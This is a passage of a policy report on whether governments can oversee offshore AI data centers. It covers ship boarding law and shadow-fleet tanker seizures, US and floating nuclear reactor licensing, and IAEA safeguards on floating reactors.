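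To prepare for such refusals, the United States signed agreements with 11 flag states, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. These states include Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands. An American officer who suspects a ship asks its registry for permission to board. Under the agreement with Liberia, the officer can treat two hours without a reply as permission. The Nautilus Institute (2011) notes that most of the world's ships fly the flags of countries with agreements. An open registry can therefore make a ship easier to board. Small flag states depend on good relations with large trading countries, and a registry has little reason to defend one customer against the US government.

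The Congressional Research Service's *Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI)* (2010) notes that the initiative's effectiveness may be difficult to measure, partly because similar interceptions took place before it existed. A Council on Foreign Relations paper credits the PSI with more than two dozen interceptions. It also describes how Belize let the United States board a ship bound for Myanmar. The Americans chose not to, for political reasons, but the ship turned back to North Korea anyway. Legal objections to the PSI have weakened over time. *The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and Interdiction at Sea* (Su, 2012), written from a Chinese perspective, finds that operations in the PSI's first decade were largely consistent with international law.

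### What would bring AI chips under a similar scheme?

AI chips fall outside the PSI. A shipment to a nuclear weapons laboratory might count as related technology, but chips for training a commercial model would not. Extending the scheme to them would take several changes:

1. Governments would have to agree on a target. The PSI covers goods in transit, so it would suit a shipment of chips to a barge better than a barge that is already computing.
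2. Some country with jurisdiction would have to make the shipment or the computing illegal. Otherwise a navy would be in the same position as with the *So San*, able to look but not to seize.
3. The United States would have to renegotiate its 11 boarding agreements, which cover only weapons of mass destruction, their delivery systems and related materials.
4. Countries that make or host AI chips would have to share intelligence about who is buying them, as PSI members do about missile parts.

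The agreements would probably be the easiest part, since the registries have already accepted the principle. Agreeing on what to ban would be harder. Most governments oppose the spread of nuclear weapons to other countries, but many want more AI data centers. A 2005 treaty makes it a crime to ship such weapons for prohibited purposes but still requires the flag state's consent before anyone boards a ship, and a treaty on AI would be unlikely to go further.

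### Tanker boardings in 2025 and 2026

Governments became much more willing to board tankers in 2025 and 2026. The table gives nine of the cases, including one failed attempt:

| Ship and date | Government | Flag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Kiwala*, April 2025 | Estonia | Djibouti, not valid | Held about two weeks over faults |
| *Jaguar*, May 2025 | Estonia | No valid flag | Refused to stop and reached Russian waters |
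| *Boracay*, September 2025 | France | Benin, false | Sailed on within a week; captain charged |
| *Skipper*, December 2025 | United States | Guyana, false | Seized with its oil |
| *Marinera*, January 2026 | United States | Russia, acquired during the chase | Seized |
| *Grinch*, January 2026 | France | Comoros, false | Released in February after a payment of several million euros |
| *Smyrtos*, June 2026 | Britain | Cameroon | Seized |
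| *Midag*, November 2026 | EU | Zimbabwe, false | Allowed to sail on |
| *Soufia 1*, December 2026 | EU | None | Allowed to sail on |

A missing or false flag was the usual reason for boarding. Diplomats often helped create this problem by pressing registries to delete sanctioned tankers, some of whose owners then turned to fake registrations. Sea and Job's *A Structural Shift in Russia’s Shadow Fleet* reports that more than 300 tankers in the Russian, Iranian and Venezuelan trades moved to fraudulent flags during 2025. An AI company's barge could lose a valid flag of convenience in the same way, through a letter from the registry.

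National law determines what happens after the boarding. On December 1, Spanish marines from an EU naval mission boarded the *Soufia 1* in the Arabian Sea, checked its papers and confirmed that it had no nationality. gCaptain's *EU Releases Stateless Shadow Fleet Tanker Following Landmark Indian Ocean Boarding* (2026) explains that Article 110 allowed them to check the flag but did not automatically allow them to seize the ship for breaking sanctions. Two weeks earlier, a separate EU mission had released the *Midag* in the Mediterranean after confirming that its flag was false, as The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026) reports. Both ships were released, just as the *So San* was allowed to sail on to Yemen 24 years earlier.

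The United States goes further: its courts treat a stateless ship as open to the jurisdiction of any country, and prosecutors obtained warrants to seize tankers. Britain boarded the *Smyrtos* in the English Channel, although The Maritime Executive's *Britain Seizes its First Shadow Fleet Tanker* (2026) describes the ship as flying Cameroon's flag. FleetLeaks' *Europe's Crackdown on False-Flagged Ships Yields Results* (2026) attributes the boarding to a breach of sanctions on Russia. The main threat to a data center barge would come from countries that have both a navy and a law against what the barge is doing.

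Releasing a ship can undo much of what detaining it achieved. Estonia held the tanker *Kiwala* in April 2025, and France boarded the same ship in September, when it was called the *Boracay*. Vladimir Putin called the French boarding piracy, and Venezuela's government used the same word about the *Skipper*.

The crackdown has had some effect. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a nonprofit, counted 101 shadow tankers with false flags in October 2025 and 45 at the end of June 2026, according to FleetLeaks. Authorities detained 13 tankers in European and British waters in the first half of 2026. That is about 1 percent of the fleet that Ukraine tracks, so the risk of detention is still low.

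On December 4, France, Britain and more than 20 partners agreed to board more ships. According to gCaptain's *More Than 20 Nations Agree to Step Up Boardings* (2026), the agreement creates no new right to seize them, and the United States is not listed as a supporter.

### Why a data center is easier to stop than a tanker

The shadow fleet survives largely because it has so many ships that seizing one tanker barely reduces Russia's exports. A developer with a single barge, however, could lose everything in one boarding. Panthalassa's plan for many small wave nodes would spread the risk, but those nodes are poorly suited to training large models.

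The barge would also put more money at risk than a tanker. A typical tanker in this trade carries about 700,000 barrels, worth some $67 million at $96 a barrel, in an old hull that is relatively cheap to replace. TechRadar's valuation of Del Complex's imaginary cargo comes to $50,000 per chip, so the 12,000 chips for a frontier training run might cost $600 million. Banks and insurers would want a reliable flag before financing or insuring that much hardware, and reliable registries tend to cooperate with large governments.

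A tanker can hide among thousands of similar ships, and it needs protection only until it unloads, after which the oil is hard to tell from any other. A data center moored at sea needs protection for as long as it operates, in a place its suppliers know and satellites can watch. If it stays in a coastal state's exclusive economic zone for years, that state may treat it as an installation rather than a ship, and the flag would then offer little protection.

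Supplies are another weakness, and governments have exploited it against anchored ships before. In the 1960s, several radio stations broadcast pop music to Britain from ships and forts outside its territorial waters. In 1967 Parliament, rather than sending the navy, made it a crime for British citizens to supply the stations, work for them or buy advertising from them, and most soon closed. Radio Caroline continued with supplies from abroad until March 1968, when the Dutch company that serviced its two ships towed them away over unpaid bills. Governments later added unauthorized broadcasting to the grounds for boarding in Article 110. The definition covers radio and television for the general public, so it would not apply to a data center. The change does show that governments can add a ground when enough of them object to an offshore business.

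A ban on supplies would work well against a company that sells computing over many years, because its barge needs a data link and regular deliveries of fuel, spare parts and newer chips. The suppliers are on land, where a court can act against them.

Supply bans would do much less against a single training run, which can continue without a data link. Running at 20 MW for 100 days would take about 7,000 tonnes of liquefied gas, or roughly 15,500 cubic meters. Small gas carriers can hold that much, so the operator could load all the fuel and spare chips before leaving port. Once the owner had copied the finished model ashore, seizing the barge would not recover the model. Governments would have about three months to notice the barge, find a legal ground for seizing it and send a ship. European forces have boarded tankers faster than that, but they had been watching those tankers for years and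 already had sanctions laws to apply.

### If a government shelters the barge

These weaknesses matter less if a government wants to protect the data center, as a small state might for money. By Thomas's figures, a 30 MW barge could bring in $300 to $360 million a year, and even a few percent of that would be far more than a registry normally earns from one vessel. The state could refuse every request to board, and with a valid flag the barge would not be stateless. But the countries whose companies buy the computing could threaten the state with sanctions or restrict other ships flying its flag in their ports. Similar pressure has already persuaded several registries to remove tankers from their registers.

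A powerful flag state is harder to pressure than a weaker registry. Many shadow tankers have moved to Russia's own flag, and the share of the shadow fleet flying it rose from 3 percent in May 2025 to nearly 24 percent in the first quarter of 2026. *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying 'Round the Russian Flag?*, from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the shift to the shrinking number of other flags available and the growing risk of detention. Windward, a maritime data company, counts 98 tankers that moved to the Russian flag in 2025 and 2026. A navy has no right under Article 110 to board a ship with a valid Russian flag on the high seas.

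Russia has also used, or at least threatened, force to protect tankers. When Estonia tried to stop the *Jaguar*, a Russian fighter jet entered Estonian airspace. Braw's *The shadow fleet is undermining the maritime order more brazenly than ever* reports that Russian warships now escort tankers through the English Channel and the Baltic. Boarding a ship under naval escort could start a battle, and few governments would risk that over a data center unless they thought its AI was very dangerous.

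Even Russia's flag did not always prevent seizure. The United States began chasing the *Marinera* in the Caribbean in December 2025, when it was called *Bella 1*. During the chase, the crew painted a Russian flag on the hull and Russia added the ship to its register. American forces seized it in the North Atlantic on the grounds that it had been stateless when the chase began and that a US court had issued a warrant. Russia objected that no state may use force against ships properly registered in another state. Article 92 bars a ship from changing its flag during a voyage unless its ownership or registry really changes, and the two governments disagreed about whether this change counted. An AI company that changed its data center's flag only when a navy was approaching could face the same argument.

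A state could offer stronger protection by running the data center itself. Article 96 gives ships that a state owns or operates complete immunity on the high seas if they are used only for non-commercial government service. A military AI project might qualify, but a commercial AI service would not. A government willing to do this could instead keep the barge in one of its own ports, where no foreign navy may board it without permission, whatever flag it flies.

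## Who must license a reactor that powers a data center?

A gas-burning barge registered in a country that protects it needs little from other governments except fuel and chips. A barge with a reactor also needs a license for the reactor, at least in any country with a nuclear regulator. American law requires a federal license for a reactor of any size, including one of 20 MW. By comparison, a 20 MW gas plant is small enough to avoid the stricter air review, and a 20 MW load is too small for Texas's disclosure rules to apply.

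### What a nuclear regulator reviews

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian reactors. An air permit limits what comes out of a gas plant's exhaust, whereas the NRC reviews nearly the whole plant and the company behind it:

- *Design.* The applicant has to show, through analysis and tests, that the reactor will shut down and stay cool after a pipe break or a power failure.
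- *Site.* The NRC considers earthquakes, floods and how many people live nearby.
- *Operator.* The company must be able to pay for running the plant and eventually dismantling it, and there are limits on foreign ownership. The NRC also examines the people who will work at the controls.
- *Security.* The plant needs protection against sabotage, theft and cyberattacks.
- *Fuel.* The operator has to account for its uranium and store the used fuel safely.
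- *Emergency plan.* The operator must be ready to warn and protect the neighbors.

Inspectors keep checking the plant once it is running, and the NRC can order it to shut down. In March 1987, the agency ordered both reactors at Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, to stop because operators had been sleeping in the control room. Neither ran again for about two years. The plant's customers got electricity from other plants in the meantime, but an off-grid data center with a single reactor could not.

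Nothing on the list concerns what customers do with the electricity. The Atomic Energy Act forbids the NRC to issue a license that would be "inimical to the common defense and security", and an official worried about an AI model might try to rely on that clause. But a federal appeals court read it narrowly in 1968, as mainly about keeping nuclear material and secrets out of hostile hands. The official could also try to raise the concern in the NRC's environmental review, which considers why the applicant needs the plant. That may soon become harder, because in July 2026 the NRC proposed limiting these reviews to effects within its own legal authority, as Kriha, Pribyl and colleagues (2026) explain in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Marine Minerals Administration Sign Nuclear Energy Projects MOU*.

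### The American routes to a license

The NRC wrote its older rules for large water-cooled reactors. Under Part 50 of those rules, a developer gets a construction permit first and an operating license later, while Part 52 offers a one-step process, according to Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026). Part 53, an optional alternative for reactors of any type, took effect on April 29, 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*. It lets developers complete licensing in stages and adjusts security requirements to the risk. Nuclear Engineering International reports that NRC officials expect Part 53 to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of applying.

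The 18-month target comes from *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), one of four executive orders on nuclear power that President Trump signed in May 2025. It requires the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 23, 2026. The NRC has missed the second deadline. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, told Reuters in September that the work would continue "well into next year", as Murphy (2026) reported in *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*.

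Two of the other orders let some developers avoid the NRC. One of them, *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (Federal Register, 2025), puts test reactors under the Energy Department if they do not produce commercial electricity. Each applicant gets help from a team that includes the officials with authority to approve or oppose the application. The order set a goal of three reactors sustaining a chain reaction by July 4, 2026. Four did so, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department Continues to Deliver on President Trump’s Directive* (2026). At least two of them ran at "zero power", which proves that the chain reaction works but produces no useful electricity.

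The national security order, *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (Federal Register, 2025), directs the Energy Department to approve privately funded reactors on its own land to power AI data centers, with the first in operation by November 2027. It also directs the Army to start a reactor on a domestic base by September 30, 2028, and to regulate that reactor itself. The Energy Department has chosen four of its sites for AI data centers, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, so a developer there might never apply to the NRC for a license. The legal basis looks weaker than it does for test reactors, because the order on testing justifies the department's authority partly on the grounds that those reactors don't sell power commercially, which would be hard to say of a reactor that runs a private company's servers.

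| Route | Who decides | What it covers | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | NRC | Construction permit, then operating license | In use |
| Part 52 | NRC | Construction and operation together | In use |
| Part 53 | NRC | Any reactor type, in stages if the developer wishes | In force since April |
| Part 57 | NRC | Microreactors and others with similar risks | Proposed in May |
| Energy Department | Energy Department | Test reactors; private reactors on its land | Four test reactors started |
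| Military | Army | Reactors on bases | First due by September 2028 |

Under a rule the NRC finalized in October 2026, an applicant for a commercial NRC license can cite an earlier approval from the Energy Department or the Pentagon as evidence that the design's safety features work. The applicant still has to address anything that has changed since then, such as the site.

### Reactors planned for data centers on land

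Fermi America has applied to the NRC for a combined license to build and operate the largest new nuclear plant meant for a data center. The plant would have four AP1000 reactors, of about 1,100 MW each, at Project Matador in Texas, the campus that still lacked a tenant in Thomas's survey. The NRC published *Project Matador Nuclear Units 1-4; Draft Environmental Impact Statement* (2026) in October and took comments until November 23, but it has not yet granted the license.

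A reactor would not supply power soon after it was licensed. The only AP1000s in the United States are at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. The NRC licensed them in 2012, and they entered service in 2023 and 2024. Cutting the review to 18 months would not shorten construction, which took eleven years for the first Vogtle unit.

World Nuclear News' *Blue Energy and Crusoe plan Texas nuclear-powered data centre* reports that Blue Energy, a power plant developer, has secured a site at the Port of Victoria for up to 1.5 GW, to supply a campus of the AI infrastructure company Crusoe. Gas would power the campus from 2028 and reactors by 2031. Crusoe could therefore train AI there for three years before a reactor was ready. If the NRC refused to license the reactors, the campus could presumably keep running on gas.

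Aalo Atomics, which designs reactors for data centers, has made more physical progress. Its Aalo-X reactor at Idaho National Laboratory was one of the four test reactors that started by July 4, but it started at zero power. Aalo still has to show that the reactor can produce electricity. A commercial successor outside the Energy Department's authority would need an NRC license.

The NRC has become quicker at approving new designs. In November it issued its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor (NRC, 2026). The permit is for X-energy reactors that will supply heat and power to a Dow chemical plant, according to Canary Media's *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction*. Dow's subsidiary had applied about 20 months earlier, in March 2025.

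### Floating reactors in American waters

A civilian floating reactor would need approval from at least two federal agencies, the NRC and the Coast Guard. Under their June 2026 *Memorandum of Understanding*, which replaced one from 1973, the NRC licenses the reactor and the Coast Guard inspects the vessel. The NRC also decides who may operate the reactor, while the Coast Guard sets the rules for the rest of the crew. Each agency enforces its own permits, so either could stop the plant, though they promise to consult each other first when feasible.

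Farther out, on the federal seabed, the developer also needs a lease from the Marine Minerals Administration, part of the Interior Department. Kriha and colleagues describe a July 2026 agreement that divides the work between that agency and the NRC, but the two had not yet issued guidance for applicants. The Marine Minerals Administration's *Preparing for the Future of Offshore Nuclear Energy* (2026) noted in July that no developer had proposed an offshore nuclear project.

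The NRC states in *Maritime Nuclear Applications* that it is ready to license floating reactors now, under Parts 50, 52 and 53. In 1982, after a review of about nine years, it licensed Offshore Power Systems to manufacture eight floating plants. The company had lost its customer four years earlier. However, Idaho National Laboratory's *Introductory Review of the Maritime Nuclear Regulatory Landscape* (2025) found key gaps in the licensing rules for floating plants.

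Core Power's floating plant would avoid civilian licensing by using the Pentagon's nuclear rules. The company has discussed having it ready by 2028 to power military AI, according to *How the U.S. Coast Guard is Shaping the Future of Maritime Nuclear*. It has since chosen a reactor from BWX Technologies, which makes reactors for the US Navy, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Plan Advances for 50-Ship Nuclear-Powered Merchant Fleet*. The Atomic Energy Act lets the Pentagon acquire reactors for military purposes without an NRC license. A British-owned plant that sold electricity to the public grid would fit this exception less well. If Core Power later moved the plant to another country, as it suggests it could, that country could require its own license.

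Under the military route, the Pentagon could still refuse the plant or shut it down, and as the data center's customer it might even know what the chips were computing. But outsiders would probably learn much less about the decision than they would from a civilian license application.

Bluecore, the Long Beach developer, has begun formal talks with the NRC and the Coast Guard, Schuler reports. It also faces California's 1976 law, which bars new nuclear plants until the federal government approves a permanent way to dispose of their waste. The state's definition of a thermal power plant includes floating plants but applies only at 50 MW or more, so Bluecore might argue that its 10 MW reactor is too small. That argument may fail because the ban also covers nuclear plants that the rest of the law does not cover.

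Mooring the barge more than 3 nautical miles offshore would put the reactor beyond state waters, but the cable to shore would still need California's consent.

States may not regulate the radiation safety of reactors, which is the NRC's job, but they may restrict reactors for economic reasons. In 1983 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on new nuclear plants because the state was concerned about the cost of plants with nowhere to send their waste. By similar reasoning, a state might be able to refuse reactors for data centers whose operators won't report large training runs. No state has tried this, and a developer could burn gas instead.

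### Russia's two approvals, and countries with no nuclear regulator

The *Akademik Lomonosov* also needed both a nuclear and a maritime approval. Rostekhnadzor, the Russian nuclear regulator, gave it a ten-year operating license in 2019. The license comes up for renewal in 2029, and renewals give Russian officials a regular chance to refuse. The Russian Maritime Register of Shipping, a classification society, checks the vessel. But both bodies and the plant's owner belong to the Russian state, so the maritime approval adds technical expertise more than independence.

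A company that registered a nuclear barge in Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which have the largest open ship registries, would find no equivalent of Rostekhnadzor, Russia's nuclear regulator. None of the three countries has a power reactor or a regulator that has licensed one.

A registry could hire foreign experts, but building a regulator takes time. The United Arab Emirates, which could afford the best advice, set up its nuclear regulator in 2009 and started its first reactor in 2020. A small flag state could instead accept another country's review of the design, or approve the barge with little review. Few ports would trust a license issued with so little review. Coastal states could refuse to let the barge in, and countries that make reactors could refuse to export one for it.

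### What the international rules leave out

A barge that has no engine of its own and whose reactor runs computers falls outside both the Convention on Nuclear Safety and the IMO's safety code for nuclear merchant ships. The convention, under which countries report on their reactors and review each other's reports, applies only to land-based civilian power plants. The code dates from 1981 and covers ships that a pressurized water reactor propels. According to Digges, the IMO is revising the code and expects to adopt a new one in 2030. Digges also asks who would license a reactor that one country builds, another registers and a third hosts.

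The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that promotes nuclear energy and checks that it is used peacefully, is trying to answer such questions. On August 26, 2026, it launched ATLAS (Atomic Technologies Licensed for Applications at Sea) at a meeting in Washington. World Nuclear News' *Multinational support for ATLAS maritime nuclear initiative* lists 26 countries that signed a statement of support, including the United States, Britain, France, Japan and South Korea. Nuclear Engineering International lists 25, leaving out the Dominican Republic.

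Six project groups are to start work this year on safety, security, safeguards and regulation, taking account of how owners might use the reactors. The IAEA thinks some designs could be ready in the 2030s. The supporters' statement does not bind them to any particular way of licensing.

The statement's supporters include Greece, Malta and Singapore, which are important shipping countries, but not Panama, Liberia or the Marshall Islands, which are the largest flags of convenience. Russia, the only country that operates a floating nuclear plant, did not sign either, nor did China. Countries can take part without signing, but an agreement among only the current supporters would leave out all five.

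In *A Nuclear Odyssey at Sea*, Kwong and Dalton (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubt that the IAEA and the IMO will easily agree, because each sees floating reactors through its own mission and ATLAS belongs to the IAEA. Regulators, shipbuilders, ports, insurers and banks also have different interests, so a problem could go unaddressed because each body thinks another is responsible. Kwong and Dalton recommend deliberately overlapping duties. They also expect companies to resist requirements that add cost, such as having several licensed reactor operators on board.

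Overlap would help AI oversight only indirectly, because none of the six groups deals with computing. A perfect ATLAS agreement would settle who may stop the reactor, but it still wouldn't give anyone a reason to ask about the chips.

### Does faster licensing weaken the control?

Critics of the 2025 orders think the NRC is losing some of its ability to refuse a license. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nuclear security think tank, wrote that the orders had "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because it must now submit regulatory changes to the White House for approval. Nieh rejects this. He told Reuters that the NRC follows the administration's general policies, as other agencies do, but makes its own licensing decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

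The changes reduce outside scrutiny. Newsroom America reports that a rule of October 30 is meant to settle most contested license hearings in about a year and the simplest in six months. In November the NRC narrowed the work of its independent safety committee to "truly novel or noteworthy" reactor technologies and other issues important to safety, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The executive order also calls for lighter inspection and security rules, which would affect reactors already running. A shorter review of a familiar design isn't necessarily worse, but a deadline puts pressure on officials to approve an application they haven't finished examining, and fewer inspections give them fewer chances to find a reason for a shutdown.

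A reactor license is a stronger control than anything an off-grid gas plant faces. The NRC can refuse permission before construction and can shut the plant down afterward without a court order. For AI oversight, the weakness is that the NRC can close a reactor because of how it is run, for example if its operators are asleep, but not because the computers it powers are training a dangerous model.

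The administration's wishes matter more here than speed. The order that set the 18-month deadline lists AI among the industries that nuclear power should supply, so the NRC is unlikely to delay a reactor out of concern about AI. A later president with the opposite view would have the same influence over the NRC, but would still need Congress to add AI to the reasons for refusing a license.

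## What do IAEA safeguards check on a floating reactor, and what do they miss?

A country that hosts a civilian reactor usually has to open it to inspectors from the IAEA, the UN-linked nuclear agency, in addition to licensing it. The inspectors look for missing uranium and plutonium, in case the government is taking it to make weapons. These checks, called safeguards, apply to small reactors and to reactors on barges. But the five nuclear weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) accept inspections only by choice. Russia runs the only floating nuclear plant, and the United States has most of the world's very large data centers.

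### From a country's declaration to the IAEA's Board

Nearly all other countries have joined the NPT as non-weapon states, and the treaty requires them to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. The model for these agreements is the IAEA's *Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). For a reactor, the procedure has six parts:

1. *National accounts.* The government sets up a system that records all the nuclear material in the country.
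2. *Design information.* The government tells the IAEA about a new reactor as soon as it decides to build or authorize one. The file gives the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, and explains how the operator will keep track of the fuel. Inspectors then visit to check that the builders are following the drawings.
3. *Material accounting.* The operator reports what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
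4. *Seals and cameras.* Inspectors seal hatches and containers and install cameras. A seal cannot stop anyone from opening a hatch, but it shows that somebody did.
5. *Inspections.* Inspectors compare the operator's records with the fuel itself and check the seals.
6. *Conclusion.* IAEA staff assess each country once a year. If the agency's Board of Governors finds that inspectors cannot rule out a diversion to weapons, it can report the country to the UN Security Council.

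The accounting in step 3 comes down to one sum:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Fuel for water-cooled reactors comes in numbered assemblies, so inspectors can mostly check it by counting them. The reactor also consumes uranium and creates plutonium, and the operator calculates both amounts from the energy the reactor has produced. Inspectors are therefore interested in a plant's power output, but not in who its customers are.

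### How much missing uranium matters?

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a country could make one bomb. For low-enriched uranium, which contains less than 20 percent uranium-235, this quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235. That is the amount in 1,500 kg of uranium enriched to 5 percent, or in about 380 kg enriched to just under 20 percent. A country would have to enrich this uranium further to use it in a bomb, so the IAEA aims to detect a diversion within a year. For the plutonium in used fuel, the significant quantity is 8 kg and the detection target is three months, because extracting plutonium takes less time.

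These targets rest on a deliberately pessimistic assumption. In its glossary, quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA assumes that the country already has secret facilities for making bomb parts, has tested them and has built everything except the nuclear core. Under that assumption, the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed to convert the material. It can be longer in countries where the IAEA has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

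An older kind of agreement, still in use for India, Israel and Pakistan, sets the number of inspections by formula. The NPT Briefing Book's *IAEA Safeguards* (2026) reprints the rules, which count enriched uranium in "effective kilograms":

effective kilograms = kilograms of uranium × enrichment²

A barge reactor holding 1,300 kg of uranium enriched to 14 percent would contain 182 kg of uranium-235, or nearly two and a half significant quantities, and count as about 25.5 effective kilograms. The inspection rules are the same whoever buys the electricity. They allow up to six routine inspections a year if that figure exceeds both the fuel the reactor takes in and the plutonium it could make in a year. Above 60 effective kilograms, inspectors may come at any time.

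### Which countries have to admit inspectors?

| Country | Type of agreement | Consequence for a reactor barge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-weapon states in the NPT | Comprehensive | The country has to declare the barge and all its fuel, and admit inspectors |
| The five weapon states | Voluntary offer | The country may offer the barge, the IAEA may select it, and the country may withdraw it again |
| India, Israel and Pakistan | Item-specific | Inspectors see only the plants, fuel or equipment that an agreement names |

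The IAEA's yearly conclusions reflect this difference. NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency's 2024 conclusion for the five nuclear-weapon states covered only material in "selected facilities", and that the agency noted the governments might have withdrawn some of it.

Russia therefore has no duty to let IAEA inspectors aboard the *Akademik Lomonosov*. The same would be true of Bluecore's reactor barges at Long Beach, or of the plant Core Power wants to dock at a US naval facility. A reactor in an American harbor could power an AI data center for its whole life without an IAEA inspection.

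Even non-weapon states may take nuclear material out of safeguards for military uses other than weapons, an exception that governments associate mainly with submarine reactors. The country has to tell the IAEA how much material is involved, but the IAEA has no say over the military activity and gets no classified information about it. A government might try to use the exception for a reactor that powers a military AI project, but other governments would probably object because the reactor itself would be an ordinary power plant.

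### A sealed reactor goes abroad

Safeguards become compulsory when a weapon state sends a floating plant to a non-weapon state, as Rosatom hopes to do in Indonesia. If Rosatom loads the fuel and closes the reactor in Russia, the duties divide as follows:

| Stage | Russia | Indonesia | What inspectors can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | No duty to show the design | Sends design information | Drawings, and the hull if Russia agrees |
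| Fueling | No duty to show the fuel | None | Fuel, if Russia agrees |
| Delivery | Reports the reactor's export | Gives advance notice of the fuel | The two countries' reports |
| Operation | None | Keeps accounts and admits inspectors | Seals and power output |
| Return | Reports the used fuel's arrival | Gives notice before shipping it | Seals, and unloading if Russia agrees |

Most of these duties appear in the IAEA's 2013 study *Legal and Institutional Issues of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants*. The rule on design information assumes that a country builds its own reactor, so the study adapts it by suggesting that the importer inform the IAEA as soon as it decides to import.

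However, Indonesia may not have the drawings. In *Safeguards by Design and Advanced Reactors*, a 2024 paper for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, Mayhew asks who would supply them when the designer is a company in a nuclear-weapon state. Many such companies are startups that have never dealt with the IAEA. The simplest solution seems to be for the importer to make early disclosure a condition of the purchase, but this only works if the importer knows to ask for it.

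The fuel is harder to check. Burkart and Adams point out in *Challenges and Notional Solutions for the Application of Agency Safeguards* that a sealed reactor denies both the inspectors and the host country their usual access to the fuel. Both worked for the US State Department, and they wanted checks at the factory as well as at the reactor's destination.

Inspectors who did not watch the fuel being loaded would have few good ways to check it later. Indonesia's safeguards agreement gives them the right to verify the fuel once it is covered, but opening the reactor would take equipment that Rosatom keeps in Russia. Detectors outside the reactor might not help much because its shielding absorbs radiation. Comparing the plant's power output with what the declared fuel should produce would be a useful but indirect check. Inspectors might not see the fuel itself until it was unloaded in Russia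 years later, and then only with Russia's permission. If an assembly were missing at that point, they could not tell whether somebody in Indonesia had taken it or Rosatom had never loaded it.

The seal makes the fuel hard for inspectors to count, but it also makes it just as hard for the host to steal. Indonesia would have to cut into a highly radioactive reactor, probably after shutting it down, and customers would notice the power cut. The lack of access is therefore less worrying than it sounds while the plant is running, although the IAEA still needs a reliable record of the fuel loaded into the reactor.

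When tugs tow the barge back to Russia, the plutonium in its used fuel goes with it. Russia has promised since 1974 to report imports of material that was under safeguards elsewhere. But the IAEA stops safeguarding the fuel once Russia takes responsibility for it, and Russia does not have to allow further inspections. This adds little to the risk of more countries getting nuclear weapons, because Russia already has them. A bigger practical problem is that most supplier countries refuse to take used fuel back permanently. The 2013 study recommends that the supplier and host governments settle this in a treaty before the plant leaves the factory.

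### Is a floating reactor different from any other?

The 2013 study concluded that transportable and fixed plants do not differ for safeguards purposes. But it also recommended that a weapon state building a plant for export let the IAEA verify the design during construction. These statements are consistent if the conclusion refers only to legal duties, which are the same for any reactor, and the recommendation addresses differences in the practical work of safeguards.

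IAEA staff have since given more attention to practical problems. *Safeguards by Design*, by Whitlock, Newton and Lee, lists floating plants, sealed cores and fleets of remote microreactors among the developments that could strain the agency's resources and policies. Inspectors would need to verify a sealed core's design in the supplier's country, and the paper notes that the safeguards agreement would be very different if the supplier were a nuclear-weapon state. Remote sites may also lack the data connection that the IAEA needs to read its instruments from Vienna.

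They propose that designers plan for seals, cameras and inspectors' access before anyone builds the plant. Nine countries, including Russia, China and the United States, have agreed to support talks on this early planning, and floating plants are among the designs under discussion. But participation is voluntary. Mayhew describes a deadlock in which the IAEA waits for governments and companies to act, governments wait for companies, and companies, if they think about safeguards at all, wait for the IAEA. The agency cannot approach individual designers without seeming to favor them, and its regular budget has barely grown beyond inflation since the 1980s.

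Official guidance has also been slow. In 2015, the IAEA began a second study, on reactors that leave the factory with fuel inside. *INPRO's activities in transportable nuclear power plants*, by Bychkov and Sayin, reports that the study was still awaiting publication in mid-2024. A barge could shorten the time a newcomer country needs to prepare, because it arrives almost finished. But *Applicability of the Milestones Approach to Deployments of Transportable Nuclear Power Plants*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, warns that such a country still needs a competent regulator and a working system of accounting for nuclear material.

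### Rosatom's proposal for its export barge

The most concrete plan for safeguarding a floating plant comes from employees of Rosatom, the prospective seller, and its reactor designer, OKBM Afrikantov. Prosyanov, Lats and colleagues (2025) describe how the IAEA could monitor the 100 MW export barge. Unlike the *Lomonosov*, this barge would have no fuel store and no refueling machinery. Fuel could enter or leave only through an outer hatch, a small room and a second hatch above the reactor.

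Inspectors would come to Russia for the loading, check the serial numbers on the fresh fuel and measure its gamma radiation with a handheld detector. They would then seal the hatches above the reactors, some with electronic seals that record when they are opened. The barge would sail to its customer, run until its fuel was spent and return to Russia with the seals intact. If somebody had broken a seal, inspectors could check the markings on the fuel before workers unloaded it.

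Prosyanov and colleagues prefer seals to cameras because cameras need power from the barge and space to store their images. They consider the arrangement much simpler than at a large plant on land, where workers move fuel between several rooms at each refueling. Their argument is convincing on the layout, since a single route with a seal across it is easier to watch than a building with storage pools.

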